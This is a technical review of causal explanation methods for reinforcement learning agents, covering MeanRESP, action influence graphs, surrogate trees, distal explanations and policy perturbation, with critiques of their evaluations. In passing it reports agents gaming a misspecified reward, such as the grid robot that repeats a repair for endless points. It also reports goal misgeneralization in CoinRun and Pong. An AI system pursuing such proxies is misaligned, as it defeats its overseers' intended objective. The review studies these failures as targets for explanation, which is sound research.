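Samer Nashed, Saaduddin Mahmud, Claudia Goldman and Shlomo Zilberstein explain why an agent's policy selects one action in the current state and not another by modeling the selection itself. They use two causal models, whose variables are the quantities that go into this selection. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) introduced the method, and *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) extended it.

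In the first model, the policy is fixed and the state can vary. Arrows run from the state variables, such as location or speed, to the state as a whole and from there to the action. This model answers questions about what in the present situation made the agent act as it did. The second model represents the calculation of the policy. For an agent that plans with known transition probabilities T and rewards R, the value of each state is

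V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

where the sum is over the possible next states s′. The agent selects the action with the highest value. Rewards and transition probabilities are therefore causes of the values, and the values are causes of the selection. The arrows run from the distant future back to the present, because the value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it. This is the opposite direction from the chain S → An → [Du, Db].

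An exact algorithm works on a layered graph, in which every arrow runs from one layer to the next. It starts at the selected action and finds the sets of variables in the adjacent layer that caused it, then the causes of those, until it reaches the layer the user is interested in. It applies Halpern and Pearl's conditions at each step.

Nashed and colleagues do most of their experiments with a more direct algorithm called MeanRESP. It takes a set of variables as a candidate cause and selects some of the other variables as a contingency set, starting with none. It changes the contingency set alone and checks that the agent still takes the same action. Then it changes the candidate as well. If the action now changes, the candidate is a cause, and MeanRESP gives it a responsibility score:

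ρ = σ / (t × (1 + β))

Here β is the number of variables in the contingency set and t is the number of settings of those variables that the algorithm tried. For each setting, σ increases by the share of the candidate's possible values that change the action. The algorithm stops at the smallest β with a positive score.

Suppose the StarCraft II agent builds a depot whenever it has fewer than three and barracks otherwise, and that the number of depots, S, can be 1, 2 or 3. The agent has one depot and two barracks. Of the three possible values of S, only 3 changes the action, so S has a score of 1/3. Changing the number of barracks, B, does not change the action under any contingency, so B has a score of 0. The supply-depot example lacked this test, and under this policy the published contrast between S = 1 and S = 3 would be correct.

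The contingency set matters when the agent has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose it builds a depot if it has few depots or if its army is close to the cap, and both conditions, each a yes-or-no variable, are true. Changing either one alone does not change the action. If the army is no longer close to the cap, the agent still builds a depot, but it would stop if it also no longer had few depots. Having few depots therefore affects the action in one of the two settings of the contingency variable, and its score is (1/2) / (2 × 2) = 1/8. If it were the agent's only reason, it would score 1/2.

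Nashed and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot on a grid that has four goals, some dangerous squares and places for repairs. The robot has limited time before it breaks down. In one scenario it moves left with two steps remaining, and MeanRESP gives the time to failure a score of 0.85, the robot's location 0.68 and the type of square 0.60. If the robot had gone directly to a nearby goal, it would have broken down on the way.

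When a repair costs the robot 1 point, the rewards at goals 1 and 3 are both causes of a move to the left, but when a repair earns 2 points, only the reward at goal 3 is a cause. In the second case, the robot can earn points forever by repeating the repair, so it will never go to goal 1. Nashed and colleagues present this kind of explanation as a way to discover a badly specified objective. An action influence graph with the four goals as its reward nodes would still explain the same move as a step towards a goal, because its reward nodes are fixed when the graph is drawn.

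### Cost and approximation

Testing every candidate with every contingency takes a great deal of computation. For the state-variable model, the 2022 paper gives a worst-case bound of 2^(2n) times the number of possible states, where n is the number of variables. With nine variables that each take ten values, a rough stand-in for the StarCraft II agent, the bound is about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ steps. The extended paper derives a different bound, also exponential, but describes such bounds as very loose because the algorithm stops early in most cases.

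The model of rewards and transitions can be much larger, since in the worst case it has two variables for every combination of state, action and next state. The robot's variables allow 972 states, which with four actions makes up to 7.6 million variables. Nashed and colleagues reduce the number by varying the rules that generate the values. For example, if a robot slips with the same probability everywhere, one number replaces a whole table of transitions. The graph contains loops where states can lead back to each other, so they consider only states within a fixed number of steps and delete the arrows that point the wrong way. They find influential future states with a beam search, which keeps only the few most influential states at each step.

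Sampling, the most general of the approximations, tests a random selection of combinations instead of all of them. It can't wrongly identify a cause, because a score rises only when a sampled case meets the definition, but it can miss a cause with score ρ, with a probability of at most (1 − ρ)^n after n samples. With ten samples, the chance of missing a cause is at most about 0.03% if its score is 0.55, but can be as high as 60% if its score is 0.05. On versions of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, the exact algorithm's running time rose steeply with the number of variables, while sampling remained efficient.

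Sampling only requires running the policy on altered states, so it also works on a neural network. However, the algorithm draws each variable's value from its range independently of the others, which can produce states that never arise, such as a large army without any barracks. A network's choice in such a state may reveal little about its behaviour in the game.

Testing for causes is stricter than following arrows, but the result also depends on the definition of a cause. Nashed and colleagues compared variable scores based on an early version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, an updated version, and Shapley values, which measure how much each input contributes to a model's output. Across 60 states from each of four environments, the sets of top-ranked variables differed by roughly 10 to 20% on average. In some environments, the two versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition agreed less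 with each other than with the Shapley values.

The method is also limited for a model-free agent, which has no explicit transition probabilities or rewards to vary, so only the state-variable model applies. It could establish that the StarCraft II agent built a depot because it had just one, but not that depots allow a larger army, which is the kind of information an action influence graph contains. Nashed and colleagues also state that their explanations concern why an agent chose an action, not why the action had a particular outcome.

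They criticize action influence models because someone must supply the graph, the actions must be discrete and the model needs "sink states". The first two criticisms are substantial, but the third is weak because every finite acyclic graph has at least one node with no outgoing arrows.

### Two user studies, and a missing comparison

In the first study, participants watched three short clips of a simulated car on a highway. After each clip, they ranked seven explanations of something the car had done by how well each would help someone understand its behaviour. Four came from the new method, based on state variables, rewards, transitions and future states. The other three came from earlier methods: Elizalde's relevant variables, Khan's reward-based explanations, and a method by Wang and colleagues that reports probabilities. Every explanation used the template "The car did this because…".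 The 2022 paper reports 189 participants, and the 2025 paper describes the same design with roughly 200.

Both papers report the same order of preference. The new method's explanations from state variables and from future states tied for first place, followed by Elizalde's. The new method's explanations from rewards and transitions came next, then Khan's and finally Wang's. Within each type of information, participants preferred the causal version. In one case, Elizalde's method explained a move to the right only by the car being in the left lane. The causal method added that a collision there was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty.

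Elizalde's heuristic beat two of the four causal explanations, so the ranking doesn't show that users prefer causal explanations in general. The subject of an explanation mattered as well as how the program found it. The causal explanation in the lane example is also longer and more complete, which may account for some of its appeal. Participants judged how helpful the explanations seemed, so the study doesn't show that anyone understood the car better.

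The second study, also with about 200 people, tested whether the listener's role matters. One group imagined being passengers with no control over the car, and the other drivers who could take over by pressing a key. After each clip, participants saw one explanation and rated how it affected their trust and understanding, and whether it was necessary. The two groups differed significantly only for explanations about future states (p = 0.0053, against a corrected threshold of 0.0125). The three ratings were strongly correlated (0.64 to 0.69). Nashed and colleagues caution that people report their own trust unreliably and that the simulation was not very realistic.

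Neither study included an action influence model. Both papers list it in a table of existing methods as the only other causal one, but the first study compared the new method with three heuristics, and the second used only explanations from the new method. Adding an action influence model would have required someone to draw a causal graph of highway driving. Without that comparison, the studies can't show whether people would prefer a tested cause of the agent's choice or a chain of its likely effects.

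## Whether the explanation describes the agent or its environment

In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Madumal and colleagues acknowledged that their structural equations model the environment rather than the agent's policy. A user therefore learns from the explanations why an action would be a good idea, but not why the agent chose it.

The problem is most serious when an agent does something sensible for a bad reason. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agents tended to miss it and run on to the end of the level. They had learned to move right, which had always been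 enough to get the coin.

An action influence graph of CoinRun might have an arrow labelled "move right" leading to the agent's position, and another from there to the coin. A program asked why the agent moves right on a training level would follow these arrows and answer that the goal is to collect the coin. Moving right does lead to the coin, but the agent ignores coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated this result and also trained a second agent with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level. The second agent could then find coins placed anywhere. Both agents run right on the original levels, so the graph gives the same explanation for both, but it is correct only for the second.

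One could defend "to collect the coin" as an account of training. The agent moves right because moving right led to coins in the past, and the reward reinforced the habit. The coin explains the behaviour just as food explains why a trained dog salivates at a bell. But someone who asks why an agent did something usually also wants to know what it will do next, and this explanation gives the wrong prediction on a level with the coin in the middle.

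### Guessing the next action from the equations

Madumal and colleagues did compare their original models with the agent's behaviour, using task prediction. Here a program, not a person, has to predict the agent's next action. It receives the fitted equations and the current state, but not the policy, and works as follows:

1. For every equation, compute the value it predicts for its variable at the next step.
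2. Take the absolute difference between this prediction and the variable's current value.
3. Return the action that belongs to the equation with the largest difference.

Madumal and colleagues reason that the agent will take the action with the biggest impact because it tries to follow the optimal policy. They call this a useful approximation.

The state that prompted the viewer's question shows how the method can go wrong. The agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 units, and it builds a depot. Suppose the equations predict 3 depots after building a depot, 3 barracks after building barracks, and one more enemy unit destroyed after an attack, which are changes of 2, 1 and 1. The invented equation for the army predicts 9 units after training, a change of 13. This is the largest change, so the program guesses that the agent will train a unit. But the large change comes from the equation's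 error. Training adds only one unit, so an accurate equation would predict 23 units, a change of 1, and the program would correctly return the depot.

The method would also reach the correct answer partly because the equation reflects the agent's habits. Building one depot takes the agent from 1 depot to 2. The equation predicts 3 only because the agent usually has 3 when it has twelve workers. The predicted increase of 2 therefore partly measures how far the agent has fallen behind its usual number of depots, which is a good clue to what it will do next. The equations thus reflect both the environment and the policy that generated the data, and the policy's influence may be one reason the method predicts the StarCraft II agent so well.

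The method also compares raw differences, so a variable measured in large numbers can dominate the comparison unless someone first puts all the variables on a common scale. The StarCraft II equations all predict counts, but a landing spacecraft has positions, speeds and angles. Because the method uses absolute differences, a large loss counts as much as an equally large gain.

Madumal and colleagues tested the method on the StarCraft II agent and on five standard tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), driving a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), carrying taxi passengers (Taxi), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and walking on two legs (BipedalWalker). With linear equations, accuracy ranged from 94.7% in StarCraft II to 56.9% in BipedalWalker, whose continuous actions the model cannot handle properly. They concluded that the models performed reasonably well, and best in domains with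 a clear causal structure.

Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, treat the equations' poor accuracy as the problem that the later paper was meant to solve. Low accuracy is a weakness, but the objection about the policy would remain even if the equations were 100% accurate. An equation-based program could predict every move of the CoinRun agent on the training levels and still wrongly name the coin as the agent's goal.

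### A small tree that imitates the agent

*Distal Explanations* adds a surrogate policy, a simple, readable model that imitates the agent. While the agent trains, the program stores each state with the action the agent took in it, then fits a decision tree that takes a state and returns an action. The tree can have no more leaves, or end points, than there are actions, because a larger tree would produce explanations too long to follow.

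For StarCraft II, the published thresholds give a tree with three questions and four leaves:

| Agent's units (An) | Barracks (B) | Predicted action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 2 or fewer | build barracks |
| 5 or fewer | more than 2 | build a supply depot |
| 6 to 18 | any number | train a unit |
| more than 18 | any number | attack |

Suppose the agent has four units and three barracks and builds a depot. To explain why, the program follows the path through the tree and collects the variables tested along it, An and B, as decision nodes. It then takes the depot's causal chain from the action influence graph, S → An → [Du, Db], and keeps only the decision nodes in the middle of the chain, which leaves An and removes B. Finally, it adds the reward nodes. The published answer is that the agent has four units and its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

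The paper presents this example with two mistakes. The running text gives B as the variable that passes the filter, which contradicts both the definition and the published answer. The example also gives the agent one barracks, but with four units and one barracks the tree would predict barracks, not a depot.

For "why not barracks?", the program searches for a nearby state in which the tree would return barracks. It starts with the decision node closest to the leaf, which tests whether B is greater than 2. It lowers this threshold by 0.01 and changes B in the current state from 3 to the result, 1.99, which makes the tree return barracks. B is also on the causal chain of building barracks, B → An → [Du, Db], so the program contrasts the actual 3 with the counterfactual 1.99 and adds the reward nodes.

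Barracks come in whole numbers, so 1.99 can be rounded up to give the useful answer that the agent would have built barracks if it had only two. The original paper described this kind of counterfactual only informally, and a viewer can check this one by watching the agent.

The procedure moves only the thresholds on the path to the action the agent took, so it can't answer every question. In a state with four units and three barracks, moving the threshold for An gives 5.01 units, and the tree returns training. An attack needs more than 18 units, a threshold on another branch, so the procedure never produces an answer to "why not attack?". A search over all the branches would find an answer.

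### What the filter removes

The filter is meant to discard variables that are "not causally relevant to the action performed", but in the example it wrongly discards B, the number of barracks. With four units, the tree chooses between a depot and barracks solely by B. Changing B from 3 to 2 changes the choice, so B is an actual cause of the tree's choice in Halpern and Pearl's sense. The variable that passes the filter, An, is also a cause, but a small army is as much a reason to build barracks as to build a depot.

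This happens because the filter uses the graph of the environment to judge the agent's reasons. It removes B because building a depot doesn't change the number of barracks. That is a fact about the effects of building, and it is irrelevant to whether the agent considered the number of barracks. The new method therefore obtains reasons from a model of the policy and then deletes those that don't fit the old kind of explanation.

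The deleted reasons could be the most important ones. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent that easily beats its opponent at Pong, a video game of table tennis, but cannot return the ball once the experimenters hide the opponent. The opponent's paddle probably follows the ball, so the agent can track the paddle instead of the ball. A surrogate tree for this agent might well contain a question about the opponent's position. But moving one's own paddle doesn't move the opponent's, so the opponent's position would not be on the action's causal chain, and the filter would remove the only sign of the problem.

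Instead, a program could show the tree's reasons and the causal chain separately. In the StarCraft II example, the user would learn that the agent chose a depot because it had few units and already had three barracks, and that a depot allows a larger army. The tree's reasons describe the imitated policy, and the causal chain describes the game.

### How accurate the tree is

The next table gives the percentage of the agent's actions that each method predicted correctly over 100 episodes after training. The three columns for the equations differ in the kind of function fitted. The last column is for a tree that grew without a limit until each leaf contained only one action.

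| Task | State variables | Actions | Equations, linear | Equations, decision tree | Equations, neural network | Surrogate tree, limited | Surrogate tree, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 2 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 96.83 | 97.10 |
| MountainCar | 3 | 3 | 69.7 | 57.8 | 69.6 | 88.66 | 86.75 |
| Taxi | 4 | 6 | 68.2 | 74.2 | 67.9 | 82.44 | 86.19 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 4 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 72.1 | 72.82 | 72.91 |
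| BipedalWalker | 14 | 4 | 56.9 | 56.4 | 56.7 | 67.99 | 69.28 |
| StarCraft II | 9 | 4 | 94.7 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 97.36 | 86.04 |

The limited tree beats the best equations in all six tasks. The gain is 19 percentage points in MountainCar and 11 in BipedalWalker, but only 0.7 in LunarLander, where the neural network equations already reached 72.1%. The causal graph contributes nothing to these gains, because the tree learns only from states and actions. The table therefore supports using a surrogate policy, but not the causal chains added afterwards.

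Madumal and colleagues conclude that limiting the tree costs little accuracy. In StarCraft II the limit improves accuracy a great deal, since the unlimited tree reaches only 86.04%, less than the equations. A tree that grows until every leaf is pure memorises its data, and these data come from the whole of the agent's training. The tree probably learned moves that the agent made while exploring or before its policy had settled.

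The size limit also restricts which policies the tree can represent. CartPole has two actions, so its tree has two leaves and a single threshold test on one variable, such as whether the pole is leaning to the right. This test predicts 96.83% of the agent's moves, but the agent's network may still use all four variables, and the tree can't show the other three. In general, the tree has as many leaves as there are actions. If each action has one leaf, the tree can't represent an agent that takes the same action for different reasons in different situations. If two leaves share an action, some other action has no leaf, and the tree never predicts it.

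With 22 units, the StarCraft II tree predicts an attack, but the agent in the viewer's question built a depot. The tree also doesn't test the number of depots, so it could not have produced the contrast between one depot and three in the original answer. The two papers may describe different agents, since one lists the learning algorithm as A2C and the other as A3C. If so, the StarCraft II row of the table may not compare the two methods on the same agent, even though both papers report identical figures for the equations.

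A more basic gap is the lack of a majority-action baseline, the score of a program that always guesses the agent's most common action. Suppose the StarCraft II agent attacked on 90% of its steps. Constant guessing would then score 90%, and the tree's 97.36% would correct about three quarters of the remaining errors. If the agent attacked on 97% of steps, the tree would add almost nothing. Neither paper reports how often the agent took each action. *CoinRun* (2023) shows why a baseline matters. A program that chose at random among moves to the right collected the coin 55.5% of the time, and the trained agent did just 3.63 percentage points better.

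Newer results suggest that 72.82% is not the limit for LunarLander. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, predicted their own agents' actions with ordinary decision trees and reached 94.1% in CartPole and 85.1% in LunarLander. The comparison is loose because they used different agents and scored only the steps where the action had at least one cause in their causal graph. Tree size alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since the unlimited tree of Madumal and colleagues also scored just under 73%. The data may matter more, since Zhang and colleagues recorded agents that had finished training. Their causal model did better than the plain tree in LunarLander (88.7%) but worse in CartPole (91.4%).

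### Three claims that need different evidence

An explanation of an agent can make three kinds of claim, and accuracy at predicting actions directly supports only one of them.

| Kind of claim | StarCraft II example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour | With four units and three barracks, the agent will build a depot. | In that state, the agent does something else. |
| Describing the environment | A new depot allows a larger army. | The agent builds depots, and the army can't grow any further than before. |
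| Recovering the computation | The agent built a depot because it already had three barracks. | With the number of barracks changed and nothing else, the policy still returns a depot. |

The original paper used task prediction to test whether action influence models were "faithful to the problem". *Distal Explanations* used the same measure to test how faithful the surrogate is to the agent's policy. Task prediction is a poor test of faithfulness to the problem, because a perfect model of a game can fail to predict a poor player's moves, and a model can predict those moves well without representing their effects.

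An explanation can predict an agent's actions well without describing its computation, because different computations can lead to the same actions. On the CoinRun training levels, "go to the coin" and "go right" predict the same moves, so a decision tree that split on the coin's position could reach 100% accuracy while imitating an agent that ignores coins. The same can happen in StarCraft II, where depots, barracks, workers and units all tend to increase during a game. A tree may split on army size when the network relies on the number of workers, and still predict almost as well.

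Strong agents can also depend on unexpected inputs. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) examined a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. The researchers mapped which parts of the screen affected the agent's network. As the ball approached, the agent attended to almost nothing but its own paddle. It could ignore the ball because the game is deterministic. The researchers point out that nobody could have discovered this by watching the agent play. Such maps can also mislead. For the Pong agent that failed when its opponent disappeared, they marked both paddles and the ball as important, which suggested that the agent had a sound strategy of aiming past the opponent.

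Hiding the opponent revealed the flaw because it changed one input and left the others alone. It would be easy to test the surrogate tree the same way, by changing three barracks to two and checking whether the agent's network now returns barracks. The published accuracy was measured only on states that the agent reached by itself, where the variables change together. Even this test would show only which inputs matter, not how the network combines them, and Zhang and colleagues say that their causal graphs don't recover an agent's internal reasoning.

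Later work still mixes claims about the agent with claims about its environment. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with case studies, aims to explain why an agent takes specific actions. Its method learns a model that predicts the next state from the present state and the action, then measures how strongly each variable affects that prediction. The survey reports a correlation of 0.994 and concludes that the model can answer "what would happen if I took a different action?" This is good evidence about the environment, but the calculation leaves out the policy, so it explains little about why the agent acted. This distinction shrinks when the agent itself uses the causal model. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes work by Herlau and Larsen (2022) in which the agent learns a sparse causal graph and uses it during training.

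### Perturbing the policy

Intervening on an agent is a stricter test than imitating it. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, ask why a policy succeeds or fails over a whole episode. They run a trained agent and add a small random number to each action, so the environment receives A_t + δA_t instead of A_t. The agent then continues from the resulting state. They record the total reward Y and look for a simple causal model that explains how Y varies.

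The simple model has one cause, Z, and one effect, Y, which are linearly related. Two functions connect it to the full system. The function τ condenses all the states and actions of an episode into the single number Z, and ω condenses all the added numbers δA into a single change to Z. The program learns both functions together, subject to a requirement called interventional consistency. Perturbing the real system and then summarising the result should give the same distribution of Z and Y as summarising the perturbation and applying it to the simple model.

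An invented example shows why this is more demanding than fitting recorded data. Suppose an episode has two actions and the reward is

Y = 3a₁ − a₂

Suppose also that the policy always sets a₂ equal to a₁, because both depend on the same starting state. Y = 2a₁ then fits the recorded episodes perfectly. If the researchers add 0.1 to the first action only, the reward rises by 0.3, but the fitted formula predicts a rise of 0.2. Only the summary Z = 3a₁ − a₂ predicts the reward correctly for every perturbation.

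Kekić and colleagues prove that if a perfectly consistent summary exists, it is unique apart from its scale and starting point. The proof assumes that random noise is added to each variable and that Z has some effect on Y. In ten artificial systems with known solutions, their program found the correct summary. The guarantee does not extend to real tasks, where the program has a finite number of perturbations and compares only the means and variances of the distributions. Kekić and colleagues suspect that many wrong summaries could pass this comparison. They reduce this risk by favouring summaries with a bell-shaped distribution. They also build τ from separate contributions of each variable at each moment, and can plot these contributions as heat maps.

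In the first task, an agent had to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The researchers perturbed the first 75 of 200 steps and measured the reward over the remaining steps. For one policy, the heat maps showed higher rewards when the pendulum started at the lower right and swung clockwise than when it started at the lower left and swung counterclockwise. Average rewards for the two groups of starting positions confirmed this bias. Because the task is symmetrical and the starting positions were uniformly random, the bias came from the policy.

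A second policy had a different fault. The function ω indicated that more negative torque would improve the reward, especially late in the perturbed period. Looking at the episodes, Kekić and colleagues found that this policy often let the pendulum tip over from upright in the positive direction, then drove it through a full turn to recover. More negative torque at the top would have prevented the fall. A surrogate tree that copied this policy perfectly would have reproduced the mistake without showing that it was a mistake.

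The other task used a simulated robot arm that returns table tennis balls by changing the air pressure in eight artificial muscles. Rewards were high when the arm swung back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and low when it swung forward too early. Balls that bounced near the net or travelled towards the outer edge of the table were harder to return. Consistent with this, more of the 400 missed balls in a plot passed above the racket or on its outer side. However, the perturbations can't change a ball's flight before the racket touches it, so the findings about the ball are based on differences between launches.

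The perturbations test which deviations from the policy's own actions would raise or lower the reward, which depends on both the policy and the environment. Imitation accuracy can't test this, because it only compares a surrogate with what the agent does. But Kekić and colleagues intervene only on actions, not on the states that the policy receives, so their method doesn't identify the inputs behind a choice. Perturbing the CoinRun agent on its training levels would show that a badly timed jump lowers the reward, but it wouldn't reveal that the agent is indifferent to the coin.

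The method also looks for patterns across episodes, so it can't answer a viewer's question about a single action, such as why the StarCraft II agent built a depot and not barracks at a particular moment. Kekić and colleagues contrast it with action influence models, which explain individual actions but, unlike their method, need a graph in advance. Adding a small number to an action also makes sense for torque or air pressure but not for "build a depot". For such discrete actions, they suggest perturbing the continuous parameters from which the policy draws its choice, but they have not tried this. The method also takes a lot of computation. Each policy needed 100,000 different perturbations with 100 episodes each, which took about 150 processor-core hours for a pendulum policy and 3,400 for the table tennis robot.

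## Opportunity chains and distal actions

The causal chain for a new supply depot, S → An → [Du, Db], shows that depots lead to a larger army but omits the training needed before the army can grow. *Distal Explanations for Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper on the surrogate tree, adds this step by also naming the distal action, a later action that the present one makes possible.

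### Five kinds of causal chain

The idea comes from psychology, where Denis Hilton and colleagues distinguish five kinds of causal chain by how the earlier event affects the later one. The examples below are from Miller's survey.

| Kind of chain | How the events relate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | A and B together cause C, in either order. | Two people each flip a coin and win if both coins land heads. |
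| Coincidental | A causes B this time, but not in general. | Someone smokes a cigarette, and the house burns down. |
| Unfolding | A causes B, and B causes C. | Someone presses a switch, current flows, and the light turns on. |
| Opportunity | A enables B, and B causes C. | Someone installs a switch, which lets a person press it later and turn on the light. |
| Pre-emptive | One event causes C before another can. | A woman unlocks the car with her key before her husband presses the remote. |

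Madumal and colleagues illustrate the opportunity chain with a storm that leaves water on the ground. The next day there is ice, and someone slips on it and has an accident. The storm enabled the ice, and the ice caused the accident. However, water freezes by itself on a cold night, so the storm can look like the start of an unfolding chain. Installing a light switch is a clearer example, because it doesn't make anybody press the switch. Similarly, building barracks lets the agent train units, but its policy still has to select that action.

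"Distal" means different things in the two fields. Psychologists look back from an outcome. In *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010) call the more recent cause "proximal" and the less recent one "distal", so the storm would be distal and the ice proximal. Madumal and colleagues instead look ahead from the agent's present action and call B, the ice, distal. When the agent builds barracks, training a unit is B, and it is distal because it lies in the future.

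The event being explained also changes. Psychologists ask people to explain C, the outcome, by choosing among the events that led to it. A viewer of StarCraft II instead asks about A, the agent's present action, and the answer refers to B and C, which haven't happened yet. In *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007) studied chains that ended in a bad outcome such as a forest fire. Their participants judged voluntary human actions to be better explanations than physical causes, mainly because they thought society could control such actions. This preference may not carry over, because social control isn't relevant to understanding why an agent built barracks.

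Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014), in *The good, the bad, and the timely*, report earlier research on opportunity chains in which people named only the later event as the cause if both events were physical, but named both if both were human actions. An agent's two actions resemble the second case if people treat a game agent as they would a person. The result suggests that people see an enabling action as a cause of the outcome, but it doesn't show that they would explain that action by what it made possible.

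### What people wrote about the agents

Madumal and colleagues therefore collected their own data by showing 30 people agents playing StarCraft II, with one of three kinds of accompanying text. Some participants read only a description of what the agent was doing, some read explanations based on states and actions, of the type that Khan and colleagues proposed, and some read causal explanations from an action influence model. The participants then watched new behaviour and wrote eight explanations each, for a total of 240.

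Madumal and colleagues sorted the explanations by theme, using nine codes. The two most frequent codes marked references to the agent's actions and to features of the situation. The third, "temporal", marked references to the agent's future actions. Many participants also mentioned the agent's goal. In one of the quoted explanations, the agent wants barracks so that it can train soldiers, who will attack. This is an opportunity chain that includes a distal action, written without prompting from a template.

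Causal language appeared in all three conditions, including the one without explanations, so the participants were not simply copying the style of the causal texts.

The "temporal" code is broader than the concept of an opportunity chain. The explanation "it has enough soldiers and will attack soon" would count as temporal because it refers to a future action, but it doesn't claim that anything the agent is doing now makes the attack possible. To measure how often people use opportunity chains, a coder would have to separate statements that one action allows another from statements that one action follows another. Madumal and colleagues treat the temporal code as confirming that people use opportunity chains frequently. Their introduction goes further and describes the explanations as "predominantly" about a dependent future action, which overstates the result because the temporal code ranked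 third among nine codes.

The 240 explanations also came from only 30 people. If a few of them mentioned the future every time, each could add eight explanations to the count. A better measure would be the number of participants who wrote at least once that one action enabled another. The study still shows that some people explain an agent's action by a later one, which is enough to make the idea worth trying.

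### Predicting the next action on the chain

Madumal and colleagues define the distal action as the later action that depends most on the agent having taken its current one. They note that a program with a model of the environment could find such actions from the rules, since it would know what each action requires. A model-free agent has no such model, so they approximate the distal action by predicting it from the agent's past behaviour.

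The predictor is a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one element at a time and carries information forward. It has one hidden layer of 10 units and is trained in batches of 100 examples. Each element of the sequence contains a state and the action the agent took in it. The network predicts a future action and the total reward from that action. The training target is the next recorded action that lies on the relevant causal chain.

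Suppose the agent builds a depot, then barracks, then trains two units and attacks. The depot's chain contains training and attacking but not building barracks, so the correct answer for the depot is training. The network should learn to skip the barracks. The correct answer for the barracks is also training.

The published description doesn't fit this procedure exactly. It defines a sequence as ending with the last action on a causal chain, which in StarCraft II is always an attack, and its formula predicts the next action after the sequence. Taken literally, this would train the network to predict what the agent does after an attack. But to explain why the agent built a depot, the network has to predict from a sequence that ends with the depot. The example in the previous paragraph follows the purpose of the method and the stated training target.

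The program doesn't use every prediction. A minimally complete distal explanation is a tuple

(R = r, X_con = x_con, a_d)

where R contains the reward nodes, X_con contains the variables that differ between the actual and the counterfactual case, and a_d is the predicted distal action. The program includes a_d only if it belongs to the set of actions on the current action's causal chain. If the network predicts something else, the user gets the explanation without a distal action. The same addition works for "why" questions, using the decision nodes from the surrogate tree.

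The next table shows the result of applying this filter to the four StarCraft II actions, assuming that the current action does not count as its own distal action. The definition does not specify whether it does.

| Current action | Distal actions that the filter allows | Predictions that it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Build a supply depot | train a unit, attack | build barracks |
| Build barracks | train a unit, attack | build a supply depot |
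| Train a unit | attack | build a supply depot, build barracks |
| Attack | none | all |

The assumption that repeating the current action does not count as a distal action matters when the agent is training units. According to the surrogate tree, an agent with 10 units trains until it has more than 18, so the next action on the chain would usually be more training. If that counted, the explanation would be that the agent trains a unit to enable it to train a unit. In the published example, the distal action is attack instead.

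The filter rejects one of the clearest opportunity chains in the game. Barracks require a depot, so the first depot enables the agent to build barracks. But the graph has no arrow from S to B, so the depot's chain doesn't include building barracks. Even if the network correctly predicts that the agent will build barracks next, the program discards the prediction. Explanations can't include any enabling relation missing from the graph, however often the agent relies on it.

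A program could read the table's answers, "train, train, attack", from the graph without learning anything, because the label on the arrow leaving the head node already gives the next action on the chain. S leads to An by training, B leads to An by training, and An leads to the reward nodes by attacking. A learned predictor becomes useful when the arrows leaving the head node have different labels. If the agent could train workers, for instance, the arrows from W would lead to both depots and barracks, and a predictor could learn from past games which the agent was likely to build. Madumal and colleagues' accuracy figures cover the surrogate trees but not the recurrent network, so they provide no evidence that the network predicts distal actions better than the labels do.

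### The "train marine" example

Madumal and colleagues illustrate the result with a pair of texts. The agent has 10 units and trains a marine, and the viewer asks why it did not build barracks. The counterfactual value for the number of units is 5, and the network predicts that the distal action is to attack. The two texts answer the question as follows:

| | Causal text | Distal text |
|---|---|---|
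| Reason in the present | Training a marine gives the agent more units. | The agent has fewer units than the "optimal number 18". |
| Later action | none | Training a marine enables the agent to attack. |
| Goal | more enemy units and buildings destroyed | more enemy units and buildings destroyed |

The distal text is more informative because it includes a number and describes what to expect next. But the number 18 doesn't match the counterfactual value 5, which is supposed to provide the contrast.

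Both numbers are thresholds in the surrogate tree. With 5 or fewer units, the tree would leave the training branch and choose between barracks and a depot, so 5 is the relevant threshold for "why not build barracks?". With more than 18 units, the tree would choose to attack, so 18 is the relevant threshold for "why not attack?". The viewer asked about barracks, but the distal text is about when the agent would attack.

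The word "optimal" is also too strong, because the threshold describes when a simplified copy of the agent switches from training to attacking. A better player might attack with 12 units or wait for 30. A text that used both thresholds could avoid these problems by saying that the agent has 10 units, that it would have considered new buildings if it had 5 or fewer, and that it will probably attack when it has more than 18. A viewer could check each part by watching the game.

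The two published texts differ in the number as well as in the distal action, so an improvement in users' understanding could come from either. This limits what the later study with 90 participants can show about opportunity chains in particular.

### When one action enables another

According to the distal explanation, training a marine *enables* the attack. But in the example, the agent already has 10 units and could order them to attack immediately. Another marine would make the attack stronger, but the agent doesn't need it to attack. The prediction supports only the claim that the agent tends to attack after a period of training.

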